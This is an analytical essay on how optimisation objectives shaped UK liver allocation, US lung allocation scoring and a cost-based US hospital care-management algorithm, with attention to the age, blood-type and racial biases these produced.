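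In November 2013 a working unit began comparing ways to offer livers, to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later it recommended that the Liver Advisory Group, which writes the allocation policy, offer livers by transplant benefit, the predicted life gained. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the simulations behind this choice in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They built two survival models from national records, then used separate records to simulate who would have received each liver under the waiting-list model alone, the post-transplant model alone, and the two combined. They compared deaths on the list and years of life, and the combined score performed best. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* also reports that offering by benefit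 reduced deaths and produced the most life-years in simulation.

The brief had gone a long way towards settling the matter. If one liver goes to patient $j$, the total survival of everyone on the list is

$$\sum_i T_{0,i}+\left(T_{1,j}-T_{0,j}\right).$$

The sum is the same whoever gets the liver, so total survival from registration is highest when the liver goes to the patient with the largest term in brackets, which is the benefit. (This treats each liver separately and ignores later ones.) The simulations could show how large the improvement was and whether the models predicted well enough to achieve it, but not that total survival was the right thing to maximise. American officials who later revised the rules for allocating lungs put explicit weights on several goals instead.

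### What the five-year limit does to younger patients

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers stopped at five years because five-year data were readily available and longer follow-up data were not. A patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It pointed out that a five-year cap understates what younger patients gain, and that people who die young lose more years of life. It also described how a long wait affects people trying to start a career or a family.

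In 2024 researchers in Edinburgh measured how the score treats different ages. They took the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease who had been ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, combined them with representative synthetic data, and calculated the predictions. The medians for two age groups were:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
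| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(These are medians, so the scores differ slightly from the differences between the rows above them.) Both groups had a median of 56 on the formula British doctors had used before 2018, which relies on a few blood tests, so the older group's disease was no more severe. Yet the older patients' median benefit was nearly twice as large. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients could reach one only with disease in the most urgent range. Palak Trivedi, a Birmingham liver specialist whom Narayanan and colleagues quote, goes a little further, saying that nobody under 45 could score high enough however ill they were.

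Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, where the two groups differ by 598 days. Their predicted survival after a transplant differs by only 26 days. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85 per cent of patients survive for five years after a transplant and each of them counts as exactly five, so the average for most groups is around four and a half years. Because these averages vary so little, the score mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant. The five-year limit therefore makes the score close to a measure of need, although the NHS chose to rank patients by benefit.

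A longer limit can reverse the order. Suppose a younger patient would live three years without a transplant and 25 with one, while an older patient would live one year without a transplant and ten with one.

| Limit | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| 10 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 12 years | 9 years | 9 years |
| 20 years | 17 years | 9 years |
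| None | 22 years | 9 years |

At five years the older patient gains twice as much as the younger one, roughly as in the Edinburgh figures. If the limit were doubled to ten years, the older patient would still get the liver. The younger patient gains more only after 12 years, so a modest extension might change less than the patient groups hope.

The reversal is smaller in measured survival than in these assumed numbers. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who received transplants with people who did not, over more than five years. The gain was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 or more. The large advantage of older patients disappears, but the youngest adults still gain less than the middle-aged. This comparison also has a cut-off, so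 it too leaves out some of what the youngest gain. People who never receive a transplant may also differ from those who do in ways that affect how long they live.

BBC News reports that before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average than patients over 60, and that by 2023 the gap was 156 days. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was one of those waiting. She had joined the list in July 2021 and moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital.

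### Fewer deaths, and a mistake about cancer

The scheme's designers wanted to reduce deaths on the waiting list. Allen and colleagues found that these deaths fell significantly in the first two years, that patients survived longer from the day they joined the list, and that survival after a transplant did not worsen. The Edinburgh researchers, who criticise the scheme, acknowledge that death rates also became equal across age groups. Older patients had presumably been more likely to die waiting under the old rules, so a change that helps younger patients could bring back some of that difference.

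Later figures are less clear. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the years since, which include the pandemic, NHS Blood and Transplant puts the share at 6 to 12 per cent. The NHS also began sharing these livers nationally on the day it introduced the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from national sharing, which would have helped very sick patients in regions that had been short of livers. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

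Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, report that in the first three years the score rarely directed a liver to people with liver cancer. These patients were 58 per cent more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. To find out why, Attia and colleagues simulated patients without cancer, calculated their scores, and then added a tumour while keeping everything else the same. A small tumour roughly doubled a patient's predicted survival without a transplant, which lowered the score and the chance of being offered a liver.

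The algorithm may have wrongly predicted that patients would live longer with cancer because its developers had fitted separate sets of models to patients with and without the disease. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each set might look reasonable alone, so the mistake would show up only when someone ran the same patient through both. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a single model for both groups, which would avoid this kind of discrepancy.

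Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the scheme in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment beneath Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that cancer patients tend to have more stable livers, that these patients do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The first two points are reasons not to rush every cancer patient to surgery, but they don't explain why adding a tumour to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen life. The agency had already recalculated the models in October 2022, four and a half years after the scheme began, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital.

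Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society and one of Prasad's co-authors, gave BBC News a more general defence, saying that any change that favours one group will disadvantage another. This is true while livers are scarce, but it applies equally to the change the NHS made in 2018, which disadvantaged younger patients.

### Utilitarian ethics by convenience

Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation tends to favour utilitarian ethics because utilitarian goals are easier to calculate. Under national matching, officials must write down their criteria, which Narayanan and colleagues think could be good because people can then debate a precise policy. But some criteria are hard to put into numbers. Trivedi's patients thought it especially unfair to put the young last, because younger people were often born with liver disease, while older people had more often developed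 it through drinking or other habits. No committee would want to decide how many points to deduct for a history of drinking, and any number would meet fierce objections. Adding up predicted years of life looks technical, so a committee can agree on it with little dispute. Narayanan and colleagues do not object to utilitarian rules as such, but they want them adopted through a democratic process that the wider public knows about.

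The liver scheme supports part of this argument. Its rules include goals other than total survival, such as waiting time for variant syndromes and priority for certain children, so a committee can write such goals into the rules when it wants to. There is also a case for leaving drinking out of the score, because doctors who chose patients themselves could count it against someone without telling anybody, much as Dutch grant officials once acted on their private views of which students deserved money.

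The algorithm's treatment of the young is also a poor example of utilitarianism. A utilitarian who cared about length of life would count every year gained, not just the first five. A prioritarian who looks at whole lives, as Adler does, would have a further reason to help a patient of 30, who has had less life than one of 65. The five-year limit follows neither view. The developers chose survival within five years as the target because they could measure it, just as other health software has used the cost of care as a stand-in for health.

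The score leaves out quality of life, so a patient who is miserable but unlikely to die soon gets a low score. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, one patient describes waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second year. Another had planned to end their own life if things got any worse.

### Who could object

The Liver Advisory Group and its working unit decided on the objective in 2013 and 2014. The agency publishes the objective and the list of inputs, but the weight given to each input is much harder to find, and the patient organisations asked for a clear account of the weights in 2025. Statisticians set them when they fit the models. The value of several hundred days for being 60 therefore results from the records, the choice of variables and the five-year limit, and not from anyone deciding that age should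 count for that much.

Meredith discovered by accident that the score existed. Narayanan and colleagues, drawing on a Financial Times investigation, recount that her own liver doctors knew little about it and that the health service repeatedly told her she would not understand it. She learned how her age affected the score from a web calculator built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison. She did not need to understand the statistics to change the age, leave everything else alone and see how the score changed.

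She could not act on what she learned, because neither she nor her doctors could appeal against her place in the ranking. A national panel hears appeals only about who may join the waiting list. In Bovens's terms, the scheme was accountable to specialist forums, chiefly a monitoring committee and the Advisory Group, which had also written the policy. Patients could raise concerns through newspapers, charities and an official consultation. The 2015 warning came through official channels but did not change the formula.

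### The review and what has happened since

The agency began a formal review of the scheme and asked patients, families and clinicians for their views. In September 2025 it presented draft recommendations at two webinars, one for patient charities and one for patients and the public. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. Its published response, *NLOS* (2025), advertised the webinars and describes the draft in some detail.

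According to this account, the draft recommended basing the score on need, using clinical factors beyond those in the old blood-test formula and possibly measures of quality of life. The new score should not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients with certain diagnoses could receive standard extra points. The draft also proposed a score calculator and a process for appealing against a patient's priority. PSC Support welcomed nearly all of this, but it was alarmed that the agency had gone more than five years without making changes already agreed for the existing scheme. It called for computer systems that staff could adjust quickly.

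The recommendation on age matters more than the change from benefit to need. The existing score comes close to measuring need, and it puts older patients first because the waiting-list model predicts that they will die sooner. A new score built on the same model would rank the Edinburgh patients in nearly the same order. Removing age would help the younger ones, but if age does predict death on the list, the new score will underestimate the danger to some older patients. Narayanan and colleagues describe three possible remedies. They like removing age least, though they think it is the easiest to defend to the public. The other two are collecting better data and constraining the optimisation so that recipients' ages match what society thinks fair.

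The review was complete by December 2025, according to *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025). In it Derek Manas, the agency's medical director for transplantation, thanked Douglas Thorburn and the review committee, and named Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead the implementation, but gave no date. Thorburn had co-written Allen and colleagues' defence of the scheme. Rowe, one of the scheme's best-known critics, had co-written the letter that exposed the cancer error, and now has to help replace the score. In July 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant's public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the way it matched livers to patients.

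### Was optimising the mistake?

Younger patients were already waiting longer when doctors decided who got every liver, so the formula's problems don't prove that the NHS was wrong to adopt one. Doctors still allocate livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which allows a rough comparison. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline because doctors have used them to help patients whom the score ranks low, and it wants the arrangement to continue until a new scheme has been shown to work. But these livers carry about twice the usual risk of graft failure, so a younger patient who gets one is still at a disadvantage. The official policy lists factors for doctors to consider, such as the severity of the disease and the patient's age, but doesn't weight them, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that a centre consistently undervalued some group of patients.

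The errors over age and cancer fit the other explanation better, that the NHS optimised a badly measured objective. Each came from an identifiable part of the calculation. The patient group found the age error by reading the proposal, before the scheme had ranked anyone, and researchers found the cause of the cancer error by running invented patients through the formula. A surgeon's judgement is harder to test this way, because the surgeon may judge the same invented patient differently each time. But finding the errors did not get them corrected promptly. Cancer patients waited four and a half years for new estimates, and the five-year limit was still in use more than a decade after the 2015 warning.

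Statisticians may also be unable to measure lifetime benefit any better. To predict survival over 20 years, they need data from patients who had transplants at least 20 years ago, when surgery and drugs were different. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* describes a newer method that estimates benefit over only three years. The NHS can choose between a short-term figure that it can check and a long-term one that is closer to what it cares about but much less certain.

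Better survival data would not help the algorithm account for quality of life. PSC Support and the review agree that doctors lack a validated way to measure it for this purpose, so for now someone would have to judge it case by case. An appeals process could do that, but it would bring back some of the discretion that the formula replaced. Each successful appeal would also move someone else down the list, so the people hearing appeals would need to publish their reasons.

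## American lung allocation, with weights chosen from trade-off curves

In the United States, the organisations that recover donated lungs must offer them to patients in order of a *composite allocation score*. The score adds up points for several goals, such as saving the sickest patients, giving children priority and keeping journeys short. It needs a weight for each goal, unlike Britain's Transplant Benefit Score, which ranks liver patients by one predicted quantity. Before officials chose the weights in 2021, they used a tool from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to estimate the effects of different weights.

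### How the score adds up

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules. Its Lung Transplantation Committee, whose members are volunteers from the medical and patient communities, designed the score, and it took effect on 9 March 2023. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe it as a weighted sum of six attributes:

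$$\text{score}=w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_6r_6$$

Here $r_i$ is the patient's rating on attribute $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the attribute's weight. The weights add up to 100. The table compares the 2023 and 2026 weights with two earlier sets that the committee considered, all in rounded percentages.

| Attribute | Inferred from the old rules | Community exercise, 2020 | Score from March 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
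|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 7 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after a transplant | 3 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Age under 18 | 4 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 5 | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Having once donated an organ | – | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency (a short distance from the donor) | 81 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The formulas for the ratings matter as much as the weights. Points for survival after a transplant rise in proportion to the number of days, out of the first five years, that a patient can expect to live. Points for urgency follow a steep curve. Under the 2023 rules, a patient who could expect to live $d$ of the next 365 days without a transplant got

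$$25\times\frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}$$

points. This gives all 25 points to someone about to die, but only about four to someone who can expect to live half the year. The median adult candidate in 2023 and 2024 could expect to live 328 days, which is worth 0.4 points. Urgency and survival after a transplant have equal weights, but for most patients urgency contributes almost nothing to the total.

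### Inferring the weights and asking for them

The old rules sorted patients into categories with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital, so they had no explicit weights. The OPTN hired a research firm, RTI International, to infer weights from records of how the rules had ranked patients. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that distance accounted for 81 per cent of the weight. That figure compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which is probably too far for a transplant. Over more realistic ranges, distance had a far lower weight, though still the largest. Age accounted for 4 per cent, which favoured adults over children when the donor was an adult.

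Weights inferred this way describe what the old rules did, including anything the committee wanted to change. The OPTN used them as a baseline and as a fallback in case people could not agree on anything more ambitious.

It also asked people directly, using the *analytic hierarchy process*. Participants see two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method then finds the weights that best fit the answers. If someone rates urgency three times as important as biology, and biology twice as important as distance, the weights are 67 per cent for urgency, 22 per cent for biology and 11 per cent for distance.

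The exercise drew 196 people, who took eight minutes on average. Staff of transplant hospitals were the only group to rank urgency first. Staff of organ recovery organisations put past living donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last. The old formula had given urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant. Participants from the general public nearly reversed this, giving 36 per cent to urgency and 64 per cent to survival. One participant objected to the question, saying that what mattered was the difference between survival with and without a transplant, which the British liver score tries to measure.

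Participants also had to judge hypothetical trade-offs, the difficulty that Roijers and colleagues describe. Nobody could see how many more children would get lungs, or how much further the lungs would travel, if age counted for more.

### From target outcomes to weights

Committees had usually picked weights, run them through an official simulator, and tried again if they disliked the results. The MIT team reversed the order, in what it calls *outcome-driven policy design*. Users first say what outcomes they want, and the software searches for weights that would produce them.

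The simulator replays the waiting list and the donors of 2009 to 2011 under whatever rules the user gives it. It is too slow to run thousands of times during a discussion, so the team replaced it with an approximation. In the version that Papalexopoulos and colleagues set out, they draw many random sets of weights, simulate each one, and fit a linear equation for each outcome $k$:

$$\hat y_k(w)=\gamma_k+\beta_{k1}w_1+\dots+\beta_{k6}w_6$$

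Each equation predicts one outcome, such as deaths, the median distance or the transplant rate for children. Fitting the equations takes time, but the software can then find within seconds the weights with the fewest predicted deaths, subject to limits on the other outcomes. If no weights meet all the targets, it returns those that miss them by the smallest total proportion.

In a sample run, the user asked for as few deaths as possible, a median distance of at most 200 nautical miles, and at least as many transplants for young children as under the old rules. The software put weight on urgency, survival after a transplant, distance and age, and none on the other two attributes. Predicted deaths fell from 1,077 to 932, and the median distance was 200 nautical miles.

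That 13 per cent fall probably overstates what the score could achieve without longer journeys, because Papalexopoulos and colleagues elsewhere give the median distance under the old rules as 167 miles. The run also set no limits on unequal access by blood type or height. The "optimized policy" that the committee saw in March 2021 kept the distance unchanged, reduced the disparity between blood types, and cut deaths by 5 per cent, according to the OPTN (2021) meeting summary.

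### Why distance got 10 per cent

To choose the weight on placement efficiency, the team used the software to find the lowest number of waiting-list deaths possible at each of many distance limits without worsening disparities between groups. The curve of deaths against distance fell steeply and then levelled off, bending where the weight was about 10 per cent. A higher weight shortened journeys but quickly increased deaths, while a lower one lengthened journeys and saved few additional lives. The bend came at the same weight when the team replaced distance with transport cost or with the share of lungs that would travel by air, and the committee chose 10 per cent.

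A bend in the curve is a sensible place to look, but choosing it still involves a judgement about lives and miles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going from 150 to 200 miles would prevent 40 deaths, and going from 200 to 250 would prevent another five. A committee that stops at 200 has decided that five lives are not worth 50 more miles. It may be right, since long flights cost money and tie up surgical teams, but a member who sees only the bend could easily miss that the committee has made this decision. Bends are also likely for mathematical reasons. When all the equations are linear, the lowest achievable number of deaths always follows a chain of straight segments, which bends wherever a different limit starts to matter. A change in the limit on blood-type disparity, for instance, could move the bend.

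The committee had more discretion over the other weights. Children's transplant and death rates stopped changing once the weight on age passed 15 per cent, and the committee chose 20 per cent. When a member asked whether they could depart from the pairwise results, the answer was that no single piece of evidence was binding.

The committee thus used a report of consequences to set up a fixed-objective system. People weighed the goals once, for everybody, and the formula has ranked patients for each lung ever since. The weights are public, and the OPTN took comments on them before its Board voted. People also weigh some individual cases, because doctors can ask a national review board to raise a patient's score, an appeal that British liver patients don't have.

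### The mistake about blood type

Patients with type O blood can receive organs only from type O donors, whose organs can go to patients of any blood type. Type O patients therefore compete with everyone else for the only lungs they can use. Some members worried about this disadvantage at the March 2021 meeting, but the simulations suggested that more weight on biology would increase the disparity between blood types, and that even a weight of zero might be reasonable. The committee kept a priority for type O and used the analysis to justify keeping it small.

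Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* that the simulator had wrongly let type O patients receive lungs from donors of every blood type. This gave them the widest choice of donors, when in fact they had the narrowest. The mistake probably explains the misleading curve, since the MIT equations came from the same simulator and would have reproduced its errors.

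The score also gave type O patients far less help than the published weight of 5 for blood type suggested, because they got only 0.455 points. A steep rating scale seems to be the reason. The formula for height, which has the same weight, also gives exactly 0.455 points to someone who cannot use half of all donors.

Simulations had predicted more transplants for type O patients. In the first three months of the new system they got 276, down from 308 in the previous three months, while patients of every other blood type got more. On 27 September 2023 the OPTN raised the points for type O from 0.455 to 5, and raised those for types A and B by less. The transplant rate for type O patients then rose by 29 per cent, but only to about half the rate for comparable type A patients before the change.

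Lyden and colleagues estimate what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start. Type O patients would have had 58 more transplants and about five fewer deaths, while patients with types A and B would have had about five more deaths. Total deaths would have stayed at about 105, but the correction would have shared the risk more equally. It would also, unintentionally, have narrowed the gap between short and tall patients, because when one attribute gains points, all the others count for relatively less.

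The old data are a weakness even without the coding error. A simulator built on data from 2009 to 2011 cannot show how surgeons will respond to new rules. In 2021, staff at the registry that runs it told the committee that changes in how often hospitals accepted offers would be difficult to model. In August 2025 the committee was still approving research questions for a replacement (OPTN, 2025).

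HealthDay's *Use of Composite Allocation Score for Lung Transplant Wait List Improves Outcomes* (2025) reports a Columbia University study that found substantially better waiting-list outcomes in the score's first year than in earlier periods. Other changes, such as in the number of donors, may explain part of the improvement, as with the British liver figures, but the direction agrees with the simulations.

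### The goal that was missing from the dashboard

Papalexopoulos and colleagues list the outcomes for which users could set targets, including deaths, distance, cost, and transplant rates by age, sex, height and blood group. The list omits the number of hospitals that staff would have to contact to place a lung. The patients at the top of the waiting list had often been near one another under the old rules, but the new score left them more scattered. In the first six months of the new score, the median number of transplant programmes that received an offer before one accepted rose from four to ten (OPTN, 2023), and the median time from the first offer to organ recovery rose from about 30 hours to 32.

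In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, reported that staff had been offering more lungs out of sequence, skipping patients on the list, since the score began. The weights no longer determined who got those lungs. The Board told the committee to make placement simpler before doing anything more for type O patients.

All the committee's members were uncomfortable with changing the score, because out-of-sequence offers had already fallen almost to their old level. They suggested several alternatives, including more simulation and earlier measures that the OPTN had approved but not carried out. But they voted, nine to none with three abstentions, that if the Board insisted on acting immediately, it should raise the weight on placement efficiency to 15 per cent and adopt a new distance scale. The Board did so as an emergency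 measure, by 30 votes to two, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of the meeting on 20 November. In the new simulations, deaths rose once the weight went above 15 per cent, whereas in 2021 they had seemed to rise quickly once it went above 10 per cent.

An increase from 10 to 15 sounds modest. The new distance scale changed the ranking much more, as one can work out from the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025):

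| | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Points at 400 nautical miles | 8.4 | 12.75 |
| Points at 1,000 nautical miles | 7.2 | 3.75 |
| Points lost between them | 1.25 | 9 |
| Predicted survival needed to make up the loss | 92 days | 696 days |

A patient 1,000 miles from the donor used to need about three months more predicted survival after the transplant to rank equally with a patient 400 miles away. Now the difference must be nearly two years. Most adult candidates' predictions lie within a few hundred days of one another, so hardly anyone can offset the extra distance through predicted survival. Between 100 and 400 miles, the distance penalty is about the same as before. If the committee had looked at a trade-off curve for the weight alone, with the scale held constant, it would have missed most of this change.

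The new score took effect on 7 May 2026. Patient groups had already asked the OPTN to explain its decision. In a letter from the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), they wrote that the committee had unanimously opposed the change and that the Board had overridden it. The Board did override the committee on whether to make the change, but followed its advice on how to make it. The groups also pointed to simulations in which waiting-list deaths rose among the hardest-to-match patients. A study by researchers in Cleveland, reported in RT Magazine, found that emphasising distance pushes type O patients further down the list.

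The Board had a reasonable argument, because good weights achieve little if staff do not follow the ranking. It is harder to see why the Board could not wait, since the problem was shrinking and the new rules were still more than five months away. The public could comment only after the vote, until 3 July 2026. LifeLink of Florida, an organ recovery organisation, commented and asked the Board to explain why it had departed from its experts' recommendation. LifeLink's executive director, Darren Lahrman, had attended the November meeting as a member of the Board. The change will lapse after 12 months unless the Board makes it permanent.

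The OPTN had planned to use the same kind of score for other organs. The kidney committee had discussed attributes and rating scales and requested its first simulations, and the liver committee had run its own pairwise exercise. By November 2025 these plans were on hold, and Board members discussed the lung change partly as a step towards restarting them. In January 2026 the agenda of the OPTN's executive committee included approving a project called "Optimizing Liver Allocation" for development (OPTN 2026).

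### A short list of policies

Six weights that add up to 100 can be set in 53,130 ways, even if each has to be a multiple of five. The MIT tool helps users search these combinations, much as San Francisco's spreadsheet helped officials search for school timetables. But users see only the policies they think to ask for.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, propose giving decision-makers a *portfolio*, a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every welfare function in a large family. If a policy gives $N$ groups the benefits $x_1,\dots,x_N$, its welfare is

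$$f_p(x)=\left(\frac{x_1^p+\dots+x_N^p}{N}\right)^{1/p}$$

This ranks policies the same way as alpha fairness, with $p=1-\alpha$, so a lower $p$ puts more emphasis on equality. Officials may not know which $p$ matches their views, and a small change in $p$ can lead to a very different policy.

The algorithm starts with a very low $p$ and finds the best policy for it. It then raises $p$ until it can no longer guarantee that this policy achieves, say, 90 per cent of the best possible welfare. At that point it finds a new best policy, and it repeats the process until $p$ reaches one. Kim and colleagues prove that the number of policies grows at most in proportion to $\ln\kappa/\ln(1/c)$, where $c$ is the guaranteed fraction and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This limit doesn't depend on the number of groups.

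In the experiments, a few policies were enough to come close to the best welfare at every value of $p$. One experiment used data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers and has health workers telephone a limited number of them. A single well-chosen policy achieved at least 92 per cent of the best welfare at every $p$, and a set of two achieved 98 per cent. Seven policies picked at random achieved only 67 per cent. In a simulated disaster with 12 groups of neighbourhoods, one policy achieved 71 per cent and a set of four achieved almost 100 per cent.

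These results are encouraging for officials who disagree about how much inequality matters, but they would be less useful to the lung committee. The welfare functions treat all groups alike, so a policy that gives type O patients 10 units and type A patients 4 gets the same score, at every $p$, as one that gives type O patients 4 and type A patients 10. The portfolio needs only one of these policies, though the choice between them would matter a great deal to the patients. Because distance isn't a group of people, someone would also have to decide how to count it before the algorithm could start. A short list for lungs might be more useful if it included policies that differ in who gains, even if their total scores are close.

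### Whose weights count

The pairwise exercise attracted more patients than the OPTN's consultations usually do, and they made up 31 per cent of participants. But most of them had already had a transplant or were relatives of someone who had. Those still waiting, whose places on the list depended on the weights, were a small minority. Hospital professionals made up 44 per cent of participants, so Alcorn also calculated a version that counted six groups equally, though it gave patients no extra say for having the most at stake.

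An average can hide the views of the people a policy affects most, and others may be bad at guessing those views. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to decide welfare claims faster but with more mistakes. People in general would accept a modest loss of accuracy for a quicker decision, but claimants were less willing to accept AI than everyone else. A government that used the overall average to balance speed against accuracy would mostly be following the preferences of people who don't claim benefits and so wouldn't be wrongly refused them.

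Non-claimants also overestimated how much accuracy claimants would give up, even when the researchers paid them for correct guesses. This is a reason to doubt that well-meaning officials can supply the missing views by imagining themselves as claimants. Transplant doctors know their patients much better than most taxpayers know people on benefits, so their guesses may be more accurate. The OPTN could test this by asking doctors to predict the answers of patients on the waiting list.

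Adding more patients to the panel would not produce agreement. A type O patient in Denver and a type A patient in Boston want blood type to earn different points, and someone who lives beside a large transplant centre may want a different weight on distance than either of them. Most people who will need a lung in five years don't know it yet, so they cannot take part. The OPTN could still publish waiting patients' answers by blood type and region, so that a committee that departs from them has to explain why.

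## Money as the objective in health care and regulation

The lung committee had to choose a weight for each of its goals. Prices already put very different gains and losses on one scale, so measuring everything in money seems to avoid that choice. American health systems use money to find the patients who most need extra care, and American regulators use it to judge whether a rule is worth having. But what people spend, or would be willing to spend, depends on what they have as well as on what they need.

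### A hospital programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, its objective and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers rarely get.

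The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital used this prediction as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th, the hospital sent the patient's doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

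Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients and compared the health of those with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. The gap in health arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Some Black patients had trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and some trusted doctors less or got worse treatment from them. Kusner and Loftus (2020) write in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that "treatment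 that is inaccessible is, by definition, cheaper". An accurate forecast of cost would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

To see how much the target variable mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, each to predict a different variable. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
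|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Retraining the models to predict health instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients above the threshold. The study's best-known estimate is larger, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent if the bias were removed. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The swaps went in one direction only, so a very sick white patient below the threshold stayed there. The simulation shows how large the gap was, but the retrained models are a better guide to what a different target would achieve.

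Doctors had the chance to correct the scores, since most decisions about who joined the programme went through them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score. Leaving the final decision to doctors therefore did little to correct the scores. They could consult a patient's records, but the score they saw predicted cost, and they apparently had no prediction of health to compare it with.

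Cost was an understandable target. The programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But a test based on cost could not have found this bias. The manufacturer had chosen the target, as the developers of the British liver score chose a five-year horizon, and patients had no practical way to challenge it.

The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version of the software.

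Researchers have since turned the lesson into a routine check. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, published in 2022, has users assess whether what a model predicts is a fair stand-in for patients' needs. But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found in 2024 that there was still no agreed way to routinely measure bias in models already in use. That is a large gap, given how widely the industry relies on them. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, one insurer said it used algorithms in almost every part of its business.

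*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) treats the finding as limited to one algorithm at one medical centre. This is too cautious, since the manufacturer found the same pattern nationally, though competing products may not all have had a bias of the same size. The paper is more convincing on why the mistake persisted. Data scientists may not have known how unequal access to care affects costs, compliance staff may not have known how to test for it, and doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment.

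### The case for maximising wealth

The hospital used money as a stand-in for health. Some economists and lawyers have gone further and argued that the total gain in money is a proper goal for public decisions in its own right.

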